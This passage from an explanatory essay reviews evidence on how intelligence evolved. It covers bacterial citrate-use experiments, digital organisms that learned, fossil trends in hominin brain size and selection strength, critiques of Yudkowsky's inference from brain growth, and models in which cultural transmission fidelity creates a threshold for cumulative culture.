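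Later work suggests how the population's history mattered. In *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) put the first *citT* mutation into bacteria from different points in that history. The mutation gave the ancestor a slight advantage, but not enough to compete with the other useful mutations arising then. It was harmful in a genetic background that evolved later, and became beneficial again only after further mutations. According to *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation*, some bacteria had adapted to feed on acetate released by others, which apparently altered their metabolism so that access to citrate became slightly beneficial. By then, mutations that greatly improved growth on glucose had also become rare, so a weak citrate-eater was less likely to be outcompeted by a much better glucose-eater.

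Both sides seem to be right about their own experimental conditions. When bacteria spend days with almost nothing but citrate, even a weak ability to use it can determine which ones multiply. When they get fresh glucose every day, the same ability gives an advantage of about 1 per cent at best, and is harmful in some genetic backgrounds. The faster experiments show that *E. coli* can easily evolve citrate use under strong selection, but not that earlier mutations were unimportant under Lenski's conditions.

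So a long wait is weak evidence that an ability is inherently hard to evolve. It may only mean that the first versions brought little benefit. The same caution applies to the millions of years before any ape did science. But we can't use the bacterial waiting times to forecast how long apes would take. Each of Lenski's populations reached about 500 million cells a day early in the experiment, tens of thousands of times the usual estimate for the breeding population of human ancestors. The bacteria also don't reproduce sexually.

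### Programs that evolved to learn

EQU and citrate use are fixed abilities that an individual has from the start. Learning is closer to what we want to explain. Pontes, Mobley and colleagues (2020), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Associative Learning*, used Avida to study how learning might first evolve. The ancestral organism could neither move nor learn. Its descendants benefited from following nutrient trails, where certain signals indicated which way to turn.

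A fixed reflex is enough if a signal means "left" in every generation, but an individual has to learn the signal's meaning if it changes between generations and stays the same during a lifetime. Pontes and colleagues found that learning evolved only where the environment contained both kinds of signal. Simple reflexes to the stable signals evolved first, and learning then evolved from those reflexes. This resembles the earlier calculation in which changing problems favoured a general ability over inborn skills. But learning might have had trouble starting in a world where everything kept changing, because the reflexes would not have evolved first.

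Learning was only one of several successful strategies, so it was not guaranteed to evolve even where it would help. Other Avida programs used past experience in less obvious ways. *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution* describes digital organisms that evolved a form of odometry, keeping track of how far they had moved.

These results are far from general intelligence. The researchers laid out the trails and chose which signals would be informative, and a program could do very well by learning what a few signals meant. Nothing in that world rewarded using the same ability on a different kind of problem, so we can't tell whether selection would have broadened the ability if there had been such a reward.

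## Brain growth in the fossil record

Brains rot too quickly to fossilise, but a skull grows closely around its brain, so the space inside a fossil braincase is a good guide to the brain's size. That space grew from roughly 450 cubic centimetres in *Australopithecus*, an upright ape of about three million years ago, to about 1,350 in people today.

### Reading brain size from skulls

Researchers measure a skull's internal volume by filling it with beads, taking a cast of the inside or building a virtual cast from scans. Damaged skulls require some guesswork, and dates are uncertain too. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, puts the typical dating error at 5 to 8 per cent of a fossil's age. For a hominin in the middle of the range, that is about 100,000 years, or 4,000 generations. If brains had ever tripled in 27,000 years,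 as they did in the tipping-point model, the fossils would show small brains and then large ones, with no reliable record of the sizes in between.

Body size also matters, because larger animals generally have larger brains. A cow's brain is several times as heavy as a macaque's. Researchers therefore often divide an animal's brain size by the size they would expect in a typical mammal of the same weight. González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, use these estimates for adults of our genus:

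| Species | Brain (kg) | Body (kg) | Brain size relative to a typical mammal |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo habilis* | 0.60 | 32 | 3.9 |
| *Homo ergaster* | 0.85 | 56 | 3.6 |
| *Homo erectus* | 0.98 | 55 | 4.2 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 1.16 | 54 | 5.0 |
| *Homo neanderthalensis* | 1.44 | 66 | 5.3 |
| *Homo sapiens* | 1.31 | 51 | 5.9 |

The brain grew by 42 per cent between *Homo habilis* and *Homo ergaster*, but became slightly smaller relative to the body. Some of the early brain growth therefore simply accompanied bigger bodies. *Competing models of hominin body size evolution* (Gardner, Püschel and colleagues, 2026) analysed 386 specimens and found strong evidence that bodies became much heavier in later *Homo*.

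The body weights are less reliable than the brain sizes. Researchers estimate them from bones, preferably those of the leg and pelvis, which are rarely found with a skull. The "typical mammal" is also hard to define. *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon* (Baker, Barton and Venditti, 2025) uses data from 4,679 animal species to show that, on a logarithmic scale, brain size rises less and less steeply with body size. Earlier work had assumed a straight line. For hominins, whose weights differ only by a factor of about two, the curve probably matters less than the errors in the weights.

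### Did species change, or did some replace others?

The average brain size across species can rise without any species changing. If three species have brains of 400, 500 and 600 cubic centimetres and the first dies out, the average rises from 500 to 550. According to *Through Time and Across Traits* (2026), Stephen Jay Gould and Niles Eldredge thought human evolution worked this way. They held that nobody had detected gradual change within any hominin species, and that average brain size rose because larger-brained species did better.

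Du, Zipkin and colleagues (2018), in *Pattern and process in hominin brain size evolution are scale-dependent*, tested this on skulls dated between 3.2 million and 500,000 years ago. They began with all hominins together, grouped the skulls into periods of 200,000 years, and compared six models of how average brain size had changed: a random walk, a steady trend, no change, and three in which a period of no change gave way to something else. The steady trend fitted best by a wide margin. Leaving out ten badly damaged skulls didn't change this result.

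They then split the growth into change within lineages, the arrival of new species and the loss of old ones. Change within lineages accounted for 88 per cent of the growth under a classification that recognises few species, and 64 per cent under one that recognises more. The figures differ partly because, when a slowly changing lineage is divided into two species, growth within a species counts as replacement of one species by another. Replacement mattered most between 2 and 1.7 million years ago and again around 1.4 million years ago, when *Paranthropus*, a small-brained, heavy-jawed hominin, disappeared from eastern Africa.

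Du and colleagues used absolute brain size to avoid errors in body weight estimates. In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) took body weight into account, using 285 skulls spanning about seven million years. Because family trees, dates and species labels are uncertain, they ran each analysis 1,000 times with different plausible versions of these. They found that brain size relative to body weight increased over time within species. Differences in brain size between species were correlated with body weight, not date, and the number of times a lineage had split did not help predict its brain size. The increase within species was faster in later species and fastest in Neanderthals.

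However, 184 of the 285 skulls had no body weight for that individual. For species with few specimens, Püschel and colleagues drew a weight at random from the range known for the species. This hides any trend in body weight within the species, so if bodies and brains grew together, it could seem that only the brains grew. The results held when the researchers filled the gaps in another way, but no statistical method can replace the missing leg bones. Also, only eight species had more than ten skulls.

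Still, the two analyses handle body size differently, and both find that most of the growth happened within lineages. This is strong evidence against Gould and Eldredge's account of the human case, although the loss of small-brained species also contributed to the growth.

### Steady growth or two bursts?

Whether the growth was steady is less clear. Gingerich combined 14 earlier datasets into a series of 233 skulls, leaving out *Paranthropus* and the late small-brained species *Homo naledi* and *Homo floresiensis*. He grouped the skulls into 100,000-year periods and found little change from 3.2 to 2 million years ago, growth until 1.5 million years ago, little change until 700,000 years ago, and growth again until near the end of the last ice age. Brains have shrunk slightly since then.

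Du and colleagues could not have found this pattern, because none of their six descriptions allowed more than one change of pace. But Gingerich's phases depend on how he groups the skulls. The two growth phases look no different from random change when he uses periods of 50,000 years, and the same is true of the two pauses when he uses periods of 200,000 years. The boundaries between phases are also unclear, because signs of growth and stability overlap by several hundred thousand years.

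*Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* (2026) describes a single sharp change instead. Australopithecines had brains about as large as expected for primates of their type, and relative brain size began to rise steeply when *Homo* appeared about 2.5 million years ago. This pattern does not fit well with a constant trend since the split from chimpanzees. The growth that followed still took more than two million years.

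The fossils therefore show that brain size grew gradually from generation to generation, though the pace of growth changed at least once over millions of years. They show no sign of a single jump from an ape-sized brain to a human-sized one.

### How weak selection was on average

People's brains today vary with a standard deviation of about 10 per cent of the average, which is 0.1 on a natural-logarithmic scale. Tripling is a change of ln 3, or 1.1, on the same scale, so the human brain grew by about 11 standard deviations. If this took three million years, or 120,000 generations of 25 years, the average rate was

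11 ÷ 120,000 ≈ 0.00009 standard deviations per generation

Gingerich gets nearly the same figure, 0.00011, by fitting a line to his whole series. His two growth phases lasted about 1.2 million years in total, and even if all the growth happened during them, the rate would be only 0.0002.

If the heritability of brain size was 0.5, the breeder's equation implies that selection had to make parents' brains only 0.00018 standard deviations larger than the population average. This would happen if people with brains 10 per cent larger than average left 0.018 per cent more offspring, or if the smallest-brained 1 in 23,000 individuals died before breeding and selection had no other effect.

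Du and colleagues calculated that selection of the strength biologists typically measure in living species would enlarge the brain by a factor of 1.2 every 300,000 years. They found that brain size increased more slowly than this within hominin lineages in every period but one. Anthropologists have often had the opposite impression. *Evolving a Field* (2026) discusses a proposal that implies ordinary heritable variation was too limited to account for the growth of the brain in *Homo*, and that changes in development in response to the environment must have added more variation, but the rates of growth give no reason to think so.

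Even that comparison probably makes hominins look too fast. Du and colleagues set the heritable variance in brain size at 0.006 per cent of the squared average. But a standard deviation of 10 per cent means a total variance of 1 per cent of the squared average. A heritability of 0.5 makes half of that heritable, about 80 times their figure. On this estimate, typical selection acting constantly would triple brain size in about 800 generations, or 20,000 years.

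Genetic drift is an alternative explanation for the growth. In a breeding population of 10,000, drift typically moves the average by about 0.007 standard deviations per generation, nearly 80 times the long-run rate of growth. But drift pushes in both directions, so after 120,000 generations it would typically have moved the average by only 2.4 standard deviations, far short of the observed 11. In a breeding population of 1,000, it would typically have moved the average by nearly 8, so the size of the change alone would not rule drift out. However, a random walk fit the fossils much worse than a trend did.

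Du and colleagues suggest that the best brain size for hominins changed slowly and irregularly, and that populations easily kept up with it. The arithmetic supports this. If a population closes 1 per cent of the gap to the best size in each generation, and the best size grows at the long-run rate, a brain of 1,000 cubic centimetres trails the best size by less than one cubic centimetre. Hominins would always have had nearly the best brain size for their circumstances. We could then infer from the slow growth how fast those circumstances changed, but almost nothing about how fast a brain can evolve.

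### Yudkowsky's inference from brain growth

The best brain size kept rising, and Yudkowsky thinks this was largely because brains became better organised. He argues that most of the difference between chimpanzee and human brains must lie in how they work. Selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if enlarging an *Australopithecus* brain were enough to make a human, he would expect humans to have evolved much sooner.

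His main inference builds on his comparison with efficient light bulbs. If returns diminished sharply, better organisation would have shrunk the brain, but hominin brains grew. He concludes that better organisation must have increased the marginal fitness return on brain tissue, and that neither the benefits of thinking nor those of extra neurons were diminishing sharply.

The growth does show that an extra gram of brain came to be worth more than it cost, unless the brain grew by drift or as a by-product. It doesn't show why. Nor does it show how quickly returns diminished, because the whole relationship between brain size and fitness may have shifted. Take the model in which a brain of size b brings a benefit of a·bᵏ and costs cb. To triple the best brain size, either the payoff a must rise or the cost c must fall:

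| How quickly returns diminish | Rise in payoff needed | Or fall in cost needed |
|---|---|---|
| Quickly (k = 0.25) | 128% | 56% |
| Moderately (k = 0.5) | 73% | 42% |
| Slowly (k = 0.75) | 32% | 24% |

So the brain could have tripled in size even with quickly diminishing returns, if the benefit of thinking grew to slightly more than double over three million years. A new way of life could have increased the benefit that much without any improvement in the brain's organisation, because an ape that digs up tubers and butchers carcasses has more to gain from planning than one that picks fruit.

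Brains may also have grown because energy became easier to obtain. *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo* (2026) describes how faces and teeth generally became smaller in our genus, which researchers have linked to tools taking over some of the work of chewing. If better food made it easier to supply brain tissue with energy, brains would have grown even if thinking was no more useful than before.

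A third rival explanation is social competition. If a hominin gains by outwitting its neighbours, each increase in average brain size makes a still larger brain worth having. The benefit of a larger brain to the individual could then stay high for a long time, even if nobody got better at finding food.

The timing of brain growth might have helped to separate these explanations if growth had started when the climate or diet changed. But Gingerich says that neither the environmental nor the behavioural record of hominins offers a simple explanation for any of his turning points.

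Yudkowsky says we can infer little from the growth about the size of the returns, and he doubts that selection for larger brains has been strong recently. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours, and some people today have unusually large heads and their mothers survived the birth, so the difficulty of birth alone probably did not limit brain size. Returns may have levelled off, or better organisation may now be making brains smaller.

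### Models of why the brain grew

González-Forero and Gardner made the best attempt to choose between the explanations. Their model is an earlier version of the one in which females divide their energy among brain, reproductive tissue and the rest of the body. The females use their skills to get energy from four kinds of challenge: alone against nature, with a partner against nature, against another individual, and with a partner against another pair. González-Forero and Gardner fixed the energy requirements of brain and body from measurements, tried every mixture of challenges, and looked for those in which adult brains and bodies evolved to human size.

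The best match was a mix of 60 per cent solitary challenges against nature, 30 per cent cooperation, 10 per cent competition between groups and no competition between individuals. Cooperation made brains smaller, because an individual could rely on its partner's skill and spend less energy on its own brain. Competition between individuals sometimes enlarged the brain, but left the body too small. When competitors were very clever, getting food became so hard that a large brain used more energy than it helped to obtain, and the best strategy was to breed early. Arms races either cycled or collapsed.

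These results are only moderate evidence against social competition as the main cause. The mixture of challenges was estimated by fitting the model, and nobody has measured it in any hominin. Three adjustable proportions and a choice of learning curves give the model a lot of flexibility to match two numbers, adult brain weight and adult body weight. The same mixture also gave roughly the right ages for childhood, adolescence and adulthood, which is more impressive. McElreath (2018), in *Sizing up human brain evolution*, praised the approach but pointed out that some predictions depend on details such as exactly how skill turns into reproductive success.

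How quickly the returns on skill diminish may matter more than the mixture of challenges. Whatever the mixture, human-sized brains evolved in the model only if each new skill kept bringing in a good deal of extra energy. This partly supports Yudkowsky, who infers that returns diminish slowly. But the slow decline need not have come from better neural organisation. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that it came from culture, because a young hominin surrounded by knowledgeable adults always has something useful left to learn. As McElreath notes, however, they did not model culture itself.

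*Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) uses the same model to follow brains as they evolve step by step from *Australopithecus* size. In this version, selection acts directly only on fertility, and brain size increases because the brain develops together with egg follicles later in life. Adult brains in the model grow from about 0.6 to 1.3 kilograms over roughly 3.4 million years.

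The outcome depended on the population's starting point. Under the conditions that best match our species, a population whose ancestors already had large bodies evolved human-sized brains, while one that started from a different set of genes lost its brain altogether. Losing the brain is unrealistic, but the result shows that two lineages with the same opportunities could have ended up very different. A population that faced only solitary challenges did not have to start with large bodies. González-Forero says the model gives a possible explanation of why human brain size evolved but does not establish that it is the right one.

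González-Forero and Gómez-Robles later compared the model with fossils. The model predicts that the brain shrank slightly at the end of our history, as fossils suggest. But in the model the shrinking begins about 180,000 years ago, while in the fossil record it falls within the last 10,000 years. Brains in the model also never get as large as those of people in the last ice age.

### How much of the difference is size?

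Human brains have about as many neurons as expected for primate brains of their size, which removes one reason to doubt brain volume as a measure of intelligence. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel estimates neuron numbers by dissolving brain tissue into a uniform soup and counting the cell nuclei in a sample. In primates the number of neurons rises roughly in proportion to brain mass, and the human total of 86 billion is close to this trend. In rodents neurons get larger as brains do, so a rodent with as many neurons as a person would need a brain of about 35 kilograms. Humans inherited the more compact primate way of building large brains from ancestors that lived long before the brain began to triple in size.

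Brain size is only part of the explanation. Among people today, according to Yudkowsky, it correlates with measured IQ at about 0.3, so it accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation in IQ. Some of that correlation may come from childhood nutrition or disease, which can affect both brain size and IQ. Brains have also shrunk slightly during the period when human power over the world has grown the most.

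The inside of a fossil skull preserves the brain's outline but not its wiring. Simon Neubauer and colleagues reported in 2018 that *Homo sapiens* skulls from about 300,000 years ago held brains of modern size but with a longer, lower shape. The rounder modern shape developed gradually and was complete only between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. They suspected changes in the cerebellum and in the parietal lobes, at the upper back of the brain. Christoph Zollikofer and colleagues argued in 2022 that the braincase changed shape mostly because the face became smaller. If they are right, we can infer little about thinking from the rounder skulls.

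Hominins didn't have time to evolve an entirely new kind of brain either. Yudkowsky's reason is that complex machinery has to evolve in sequence, because a mutation that helps only when another is present can't spread until the other is common. A mutation with a 1 per cent advantage takes about 920 generations to go from rare to nearly universal, so only about 300 such mutations could have spread one after another since the split from chimpanzees, even with no wait between them. But independent mutations can spread at the same time, and many small ones could have altered how an ordinary primate brain grows.

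Genetics provides some evidence of both large and small changes. The best-known large change produced *NOTCH2NL*, a group of genes that work only in humans, though chimpanzees and gorillas have broken copies. The genes arose when part of an older gene was copied. In 2018 two teams reported that they keep the stem cells of the developing cortex dividing for longer before turning into neurons, so the cortex eventually gets more neurons. One of the teams estimated that the human version began to work three to four million years ago.

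The fossils show no jump in brain size at the date estimated for *NOTCH2NL*, though a gene like this looks like the kind of rare mutation that could cause one. In Gingerich's series, brains hardly grew between 3.2 and 2 million years ago. If the genetic date is right, the gene may have made larger brains easier to evolve, but for a million years or more their disadvantages apparently outweighed their benefits.

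In living people, differences in brain size come from thousands of genetic variants that each have a tiny effect. The growth seen in fossils could easily have come from variants like these. If each mutation enlarged the brain by 0.1 per cent, a little over a cubic centimetre at today's size, about 1,100 mutations would triple it. Over three million years, one mutation would have to spread to the whole population about every 110 generations, and many could be spreading at once.

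## Culture as a feedback with a threshold

The !Kung San know how to find water in the Kalahari and make poison for their arrows. The Inuit know how to live on the Arctic tundra and ice, and the Ache know how to live in the forests of Paraguay. All three peoples have the same kind of brain. Boyd and Richerson (1996) point out in *Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare* that no other animal lives in such a range of habitats, and that no one could invent all this knowledge alone. People learn it from others and add to it over generations. Boyd and Richerson call this process cumulative cultural evolution, and the knowledge it produces is called cumulative culture.

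González-Forero and Gardner suggested that culture kept the returns on brain tissue high while hominin brains grew, but they did not model culture. Other researchers have, and in many of their models a small change in how well individuals learn from each other greatly changes how much a population eventually knows.

### How long a skill lasts

Suppose everyone who has a certain skill tries to teach it to one child, and the child learns it with probability p. This probability is the transmission fidelity. The inventor has the skill for certain, the first pupil has it with probability p, the next with probability p², and so on. The expected number of people in the chain is

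1 + p + p² + p³ + … = 1/(1 − p)

A small increase in fidelity can make a skill last much longer. With a fidelity of 90 per cent, a skill lasts 10 generations on average. With 95 per cent it lasts 20, and with 99 per cent it lasts 100.

If each person teaches two children, the threshold is a fidelity of 50 per cent. Below that, each holder produces less than one new holder on average, and the skill always dies out eventually. At 55 per cent fidelity, a new skill has a one in three chance of lasting indefinitely, and at 60 per cent fidelity the chance is 56 per cent.

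### A model of accumulation

People also build new skills out of old ones. Let n be the number of skills in a population. In each generation people invent λ skills from scratch, each existing skill gives rise to c new ones through recombination, and a fraction ℓ of all skills disappears. Then

dn/dt = λ + (c − ℓ)n

The number of skills settles at λ/(ℓ − c) if ℓ is greater than c, and grows without limit if ℓ is smaller than c. The table uses λ = 1 and c = 0.08 and starts from no skills.

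| Loss rate (ℓ) | Skills after 10 generations | After 100 | After 500 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 9 | 43 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.09 | 10 | 63 | 99 | 100 |
| 0.07 | 11 | 172 | 14,700 | no limit |

If each skill is passed down through a single line of teachers, these loss rates correspond to fidelities of 90, 91 and 93 per cent. The average lifetime of a skill rises only from 10 generations in the top row to 14 in the bottom row. But a skill that lasts 10 generations gives rise to 0.8 new ones before it disappears, which is too few to replace it, while one that lasts 14 gives rise to 1.14, which is more than enough. Without recombination there would be no threshold, and the same improvement in fidelity would raise the number of skills from 10 to 14.

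Knowledge doesn't jump when a population crosses the threshold. After ten generations, nobody could tell the three populations apart. If the loss rate is just low enough for growth, say 0.079, the number of skills eventually doubles about every 690 generations, or 17,000 years. An archaeologist could miss such growth even in a record spanning tens of thousands of years.

Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, simulated the process in more detail. A group starts with two simple traits out of a possible ten. At each of 5,000 steps, it invents another simple trait, combines two traits it has, modifies one or loses one. Less useful traits are more likely to be lost. Complex culture built up only when losses made up half or less of all events, and its richness rose sharply when that share fell from 50 to 40 per cent. The loss rate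 alone explained 75 per cent of the variation in how cumulative the culture became. Combination explained 30 per cent, and invention from scratch had no significant effect.

The threshold at one half follows from how the simulation works. Every step either adds a trait or removes one, so the number of traits can keep growing only if fewer than half of the steps are losses. Invention was also bound to matter little, because only a few simple traits could be invented from scratch. To check the first problem, Lewis and Laland let the four rates vary independently, and loss still mattered most. But they used loss as a stand-in for fidelity, and note that nobody had measured how faithfully any species passes on its skills. We therefore don't know how far chimpanzees are from any such threshold.

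Experiments give the idea some support. Researchers have had chains of volunteers make paper aeroplanes, baskets or hand-axes, with each volunteer learning from the one before. According to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, the products are more likely to improve along the chain when people can teach or talk. They can also improve when nobody understands why they work, as long as people copy the best ones.

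### Why cumulative culture is rare

If cumulative culture is so useful, more species should have evolved the ability to sustain it. Boyd and Richerson explain its rarity by first distinguishing two ways of picking up a habit from others. In the first, which psychologists call local enhancement, a young monkey that follows its mother to a fruit tree may discover for itself that the fruit is good. This can keep a tradition going for centuries, but each monkey learns from scratch, so any improvement one monkey makes is lost when it dies. In the second, observational learning, the young animal copies what it sees others do, so it can start from their improvements.

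Observational learning probably needs special brain machinery, which has a cost. Boyd and Richerson asked when selection would favour paying it. In the simpler of their two models, a skill adds D to fitness, and an individual working alone discovers it with probability δ. The environment changes with probability γ per generation, which makes the old skill useless. Social learners watch one random member of the previous generation and copy the skill if that individual has it. Otherwise they try to discover it alone. Suppose that copying and discovering take equal effort, but that the capacity to copy lowers fitness by K. Social learners can then spread when they are rare if

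δ(1 − γ)(1 − δ)D > K

Once nearly everyone is a social learner, they can resist replacement by individual learners if

δ(1 − γ)(1 − δ)D / (γ + (1 − γ)δ) > K

For a hard skill that only 5 per cent of individuals discover alone, in an environment that changes once in 100 generations, the capacity for social learning can spread from rarity only if it reduces fitness by less than 4.7 per cent of the skill's benefit. Once the capacity is common, it can persist even if it reduces fitness by up to 79 per cent of that benefit. The thresholds differ because a rare social learner usually watches someone who doesn't have the skill. In a population of social learners, the skill has had time to build up, and on average 84 per cent of the individuals worth watching have it.

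In this model everyone can in principle discover the skill alone, so the culture isn't really cumulative. Boyd and Richerson's other model lets behaviour improve a little in each generation, beyond what anyone could manage in one lifetime, and it leads to the same conclusion. An "adaptive valley" of lower fitness separates a species with simple traditions from one with cumulative culture. If everyone had the ability to copy, its benefits would far outweigh its drawbacks, but the first individuals to have it find little worth copying.

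They suggest that our ancestors crossed the valley because the machinery for observational learning first evolved for another purpose. An ape that understands what others want and believe can better predict what they will do, which is useful even if the others know nothing worth learning. The same understanding might then have let it grasp a toolmaker's goal. Observational learning would then be an exaptation, which selection could have improved once there was something to learn. Capuchin monkeys are consistent with the argument that intelligence and group living are not enough to produce observational learning. They use tools in the wild and live in groups, but in the experiments available in 1996 they showed no sign of learning by observation.

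Later models have added other obstacles. *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (2020) compares accurate with crude copying and concludes that the conditions for accurate copying are stricter, which would explain why many species learn socially but few accumulate much culture. *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* reports a computer tournament in which strategies for improving existing behaviour generally did badly when little had been improved before. Even a species that copies well may therefore have trouble starting to accumulate culture.

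### Two simulations of brains and culture

These models treat the brain as fixed. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) simulates brains and knowledge evolving together. The simulation starts with 50 groups of 10 individuals that have small brains and no knowledge. Larger brains raise the risk of death and knowledge lowers it, but brain size limits how much an individual can know. Individuals learn either alone or from a parent, and may later learn from more knowledgeable members of the group. Genes affect brain size, the tendency to learn from others and the ability to pick a good teacher. Groups that know more can grow larger. Each run lasts 200,000 generations, or five to six million years.

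Muthukrishna and colleagues counted a population's culture as cumulative if an individual with an average brain would have less than a one in a thousand chance of working out the average amount of knowledge alone. Most simulated species never got that far. When everyone started out as a social learner, cumulative culture evolved under a wide range of conditions once fidelity exceeded about 85 per cent. When everyone started out learning alone, which the researchers consider closer to reality, fidelity had to be nearly 100 per cent. (Fidelity here means the share of a teacher's knowledge that a pupil acquires on average, so these figures aren't comparable with the thresholds in the simpler models.)

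Other conditions mattered. Knowledge had to save enough lives to make up for the disadvantages of a large brain. Individuals had to be fairly good at working things out alone, because otherwise there was nothing to copy, but not so good that copying was pointless. Knowledgeable individuals had to have only slightly more offspring than others in their group. With a larger advantage, selection quickly favoured big-brained individuals who learned alone, the variation in social learning disappeared, and many populations died out.

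Where social learning did take over in the simulation, brains first shrank, because individuals could copy knowledge without the brain needed to discover it. They grew again once there was more to learn, so brain size didn't rise steadily even when the feedback worked.

The simulated species also resemble real ones in some ways. Among those that mostly learn socially, brain size correlates with group size at 0.72, compared with 0.48 to 0.61 in real primates. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because other theories of brain evolution also predict that larger-brained primates live in larger groups. The simulation's biggest gap is that copying fidelity stays fixed throughout each run, so it can show what accurate copying leads to but not how it evolved.

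In *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains*, Markov and Markov (2020) independently designed a simulation with different assumptions. It tracks separate skills, each of which takes up memory. More memory requires a larger brain, and larger-brained children take more resources to raise. Some skills help the whole group get food, some help an individual take a bigger share, and some are useless. At first, nobody has any memory for skills.

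In the simplest version, the population of about 450 to 500 is dormant at first. Now and then someone invents a skill, but it disappears because nobody can remember it, and selection works against the few mutants with more memory. Eventually someone with slightly more memory than usual invents a skill that is both useful and easy to remember. Others who can remember it gain an advantage, so larger memories become more common and more skills survive. More skills make memory more valuable, and more memory makes skills more valuable. Brains grow until a lifetime is too short to fill a larger memory.

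This feedback started only under some conditions. If the only useful skills helped the whole group, it needed competition between groups. It worked best without such competition when only selfish skills were useful. With both kinds of skill, it started at every level of competition that Markov and Markov tried. When they also let the ability to learn from others evolve, and made that ability require a lot of brain tissue, the feedback still usually started, and brains grew even larger. With only selfish skills and moderate competition between groups, it started in about half of the runs, so populations in identical circumstances could have very different histories.

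Skills in this simulation can't be improved or combined, so its culture isn't cumulative, and knowledge grows more and more slowly instead of speeding up as it did in human history. Mutations are also unrealistically frequent and large so that the program finishes in a reasonable time. We can't infer anything about real hominins from the length of the dormant phase or the speed of the growth.

Both simulations show that a feedback between brains and culture can overcome the costs of a large brain under some conditions. But both assume that larger brains hold more knowledge and that knowledge helps, so they were likely to produce some feedback. Markov and Markov think the growth of the human brain must have taken unusually strong selection, which almost inevitably implies such a feedback. But the fossils imply that selection for larger brains was very weak on average, and a slow improvement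 in diet could have produced selection that weak. If there was a feedback, each round must have added very little. A dormant phase might explain why brains hardly grew between 3.2 and 2 million years ago in Gingerich's series, but so might many other things.

### What other animals can learn

Many animals have traditions. A 1988 review that Boyd and Richerson cite lists 97 examples in foraging alone, in species from baboons to fish. Excavations show that the tradition of cracking nuts with stones is more than 4,000 years old in chimpanzees and more than 3,000 years old in capuchins, according to *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture*, a 2025 review.

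The threshold model doesn't conflict with this, because in the model a species above the critical loss rate still has traditions, perhaps dozens, but their number stops growing. It would be a bigger problem if other animals' traditions built up the way ours do, and there are signs that some do to an extent. The 2025 review describes bighorn sheep that people moved into areas where hunting or other human activity had wiped out the earlier herds. The newcomers did not migrate at first, but over decades and generations their seasonal migrations grew longer, and individuals became better at reaching fresh grass higher up the mountains as it appeared. Homing pigeons have also improved their routes when experienced birds in a pair were repeatedly replaced by naive ones. *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* reproduces this with simple simulated navigators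 that neither think nor communicate in any sophisticated way, so some accumulation evidently needs very little intelligence.

Two experiments published in 2024 tested whether animals can learn from others what they can't discover alone. Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave 66 chimpanzees in a Zambian sanctuary a box that released peanuts if they put a ball into a drawer and closed it. None worked it out in three months. After the researchers trained two chimpanzees to do it, 14 others learned. Alice Bridges and colleagues gave bumblebees a box that took two steps to open, with a reward only after the second. Bees left to themselves never opened it, even with up to 24 days of access, but some learned by watching trained bees.

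These results count against the view, common in the 1990s, that such learning is almost exclusively human. They are weaker evidence against the claim that human culture is different. In both experiments, people invented the method and had to train the first animals to use it. The bees needed an extra reward for the first step. Neither experiment tested whether the animals would improve the method or combine it with another. A bee may be able to copy a skill it could not invent, even if no bee in its population invents such skills.

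Researchers often struggle to tell whether a single animal could have invented a tradition seen in the wild. Lewis and Laland raised this problem for the stepped tools that some New Caledonian crows cut from leaves. These may look like an improvement on a simpler tool, but a single crow could perhaps invent them. The same doubt applies to much of what wild chimpanzees do.

### Better learners or more of them?

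Even if hominins crossed a threshold, the model doesn't identify the trait that took them over it. Any trait that lowers the loss rate or raises the rate of recombination could have done so. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* lists early changes that may have improved fidelity, including joint attention, an understanding of other minds, tolerance of others and language. Later ones include teaching and the simplification of difficult steps. Living longer would also help. When Markov and Markov doubled the lifespan in their simulation, the average individual knew 36 or 37 skills instead of 16 or 17.

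Some of these changes require no improvement in anyone's brain, and population size may be the most important of them. Suppose one person in a group knows how to make a fish trap and fails to pass the skill on 10 per cent of the time. If two people know how, and their failures are independent, the group loses the skill only 1 per cent of the time. A single teacher would have to succeed 99 per cent of the time to do as well. Adding a second teacher therefore lowers the chance of loss further than halving the first teacher's failure rate would, since that would still leave a 5 per cent chance.

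Contact between groups can have a similar effect. The accumulation model assumes that each skill gives rise to new ones at a fixed rate, but if people make new skills by combining pairs, the opportunities grow with the square of the number of skills, n. Replace the recombination term cn with 0.0016n², and let λ = 1 and ℓ = 0.10. A population that starts with no skills then settles at 12.5, but if it gets above 50, the number of skills grows without limit. Five isolated groups that had each settled at 12.5 skills, all different, would pass the threshold of 50 if they met and shared what they knew, because they would then have 62.5.

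Markov and Markov found that tripling the population increased brain size and the richness of culture. Tripling the rate of invention had a smaller effect on culture and slightly reduced brain size. They conclude that a larger population helped mainly because more people could remember and pass on each skill, not because it had more inventors. In laboratories, chains of volunteers also do better in larger or partly connected groups. A study of Pacific islands by Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd found more complex fishing tools where populations were larger, but others dispute that population size explains past changes in technology. Population also depends partly on knowledge, since people who can get more food can feed more children. The two are difficult to separate in a species where both have grown.

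A population could therefore cross the threshold without anyone becoming cleverer. It could also cross because individual ability improved slightly, and the model alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

### Is human culture open-ended?

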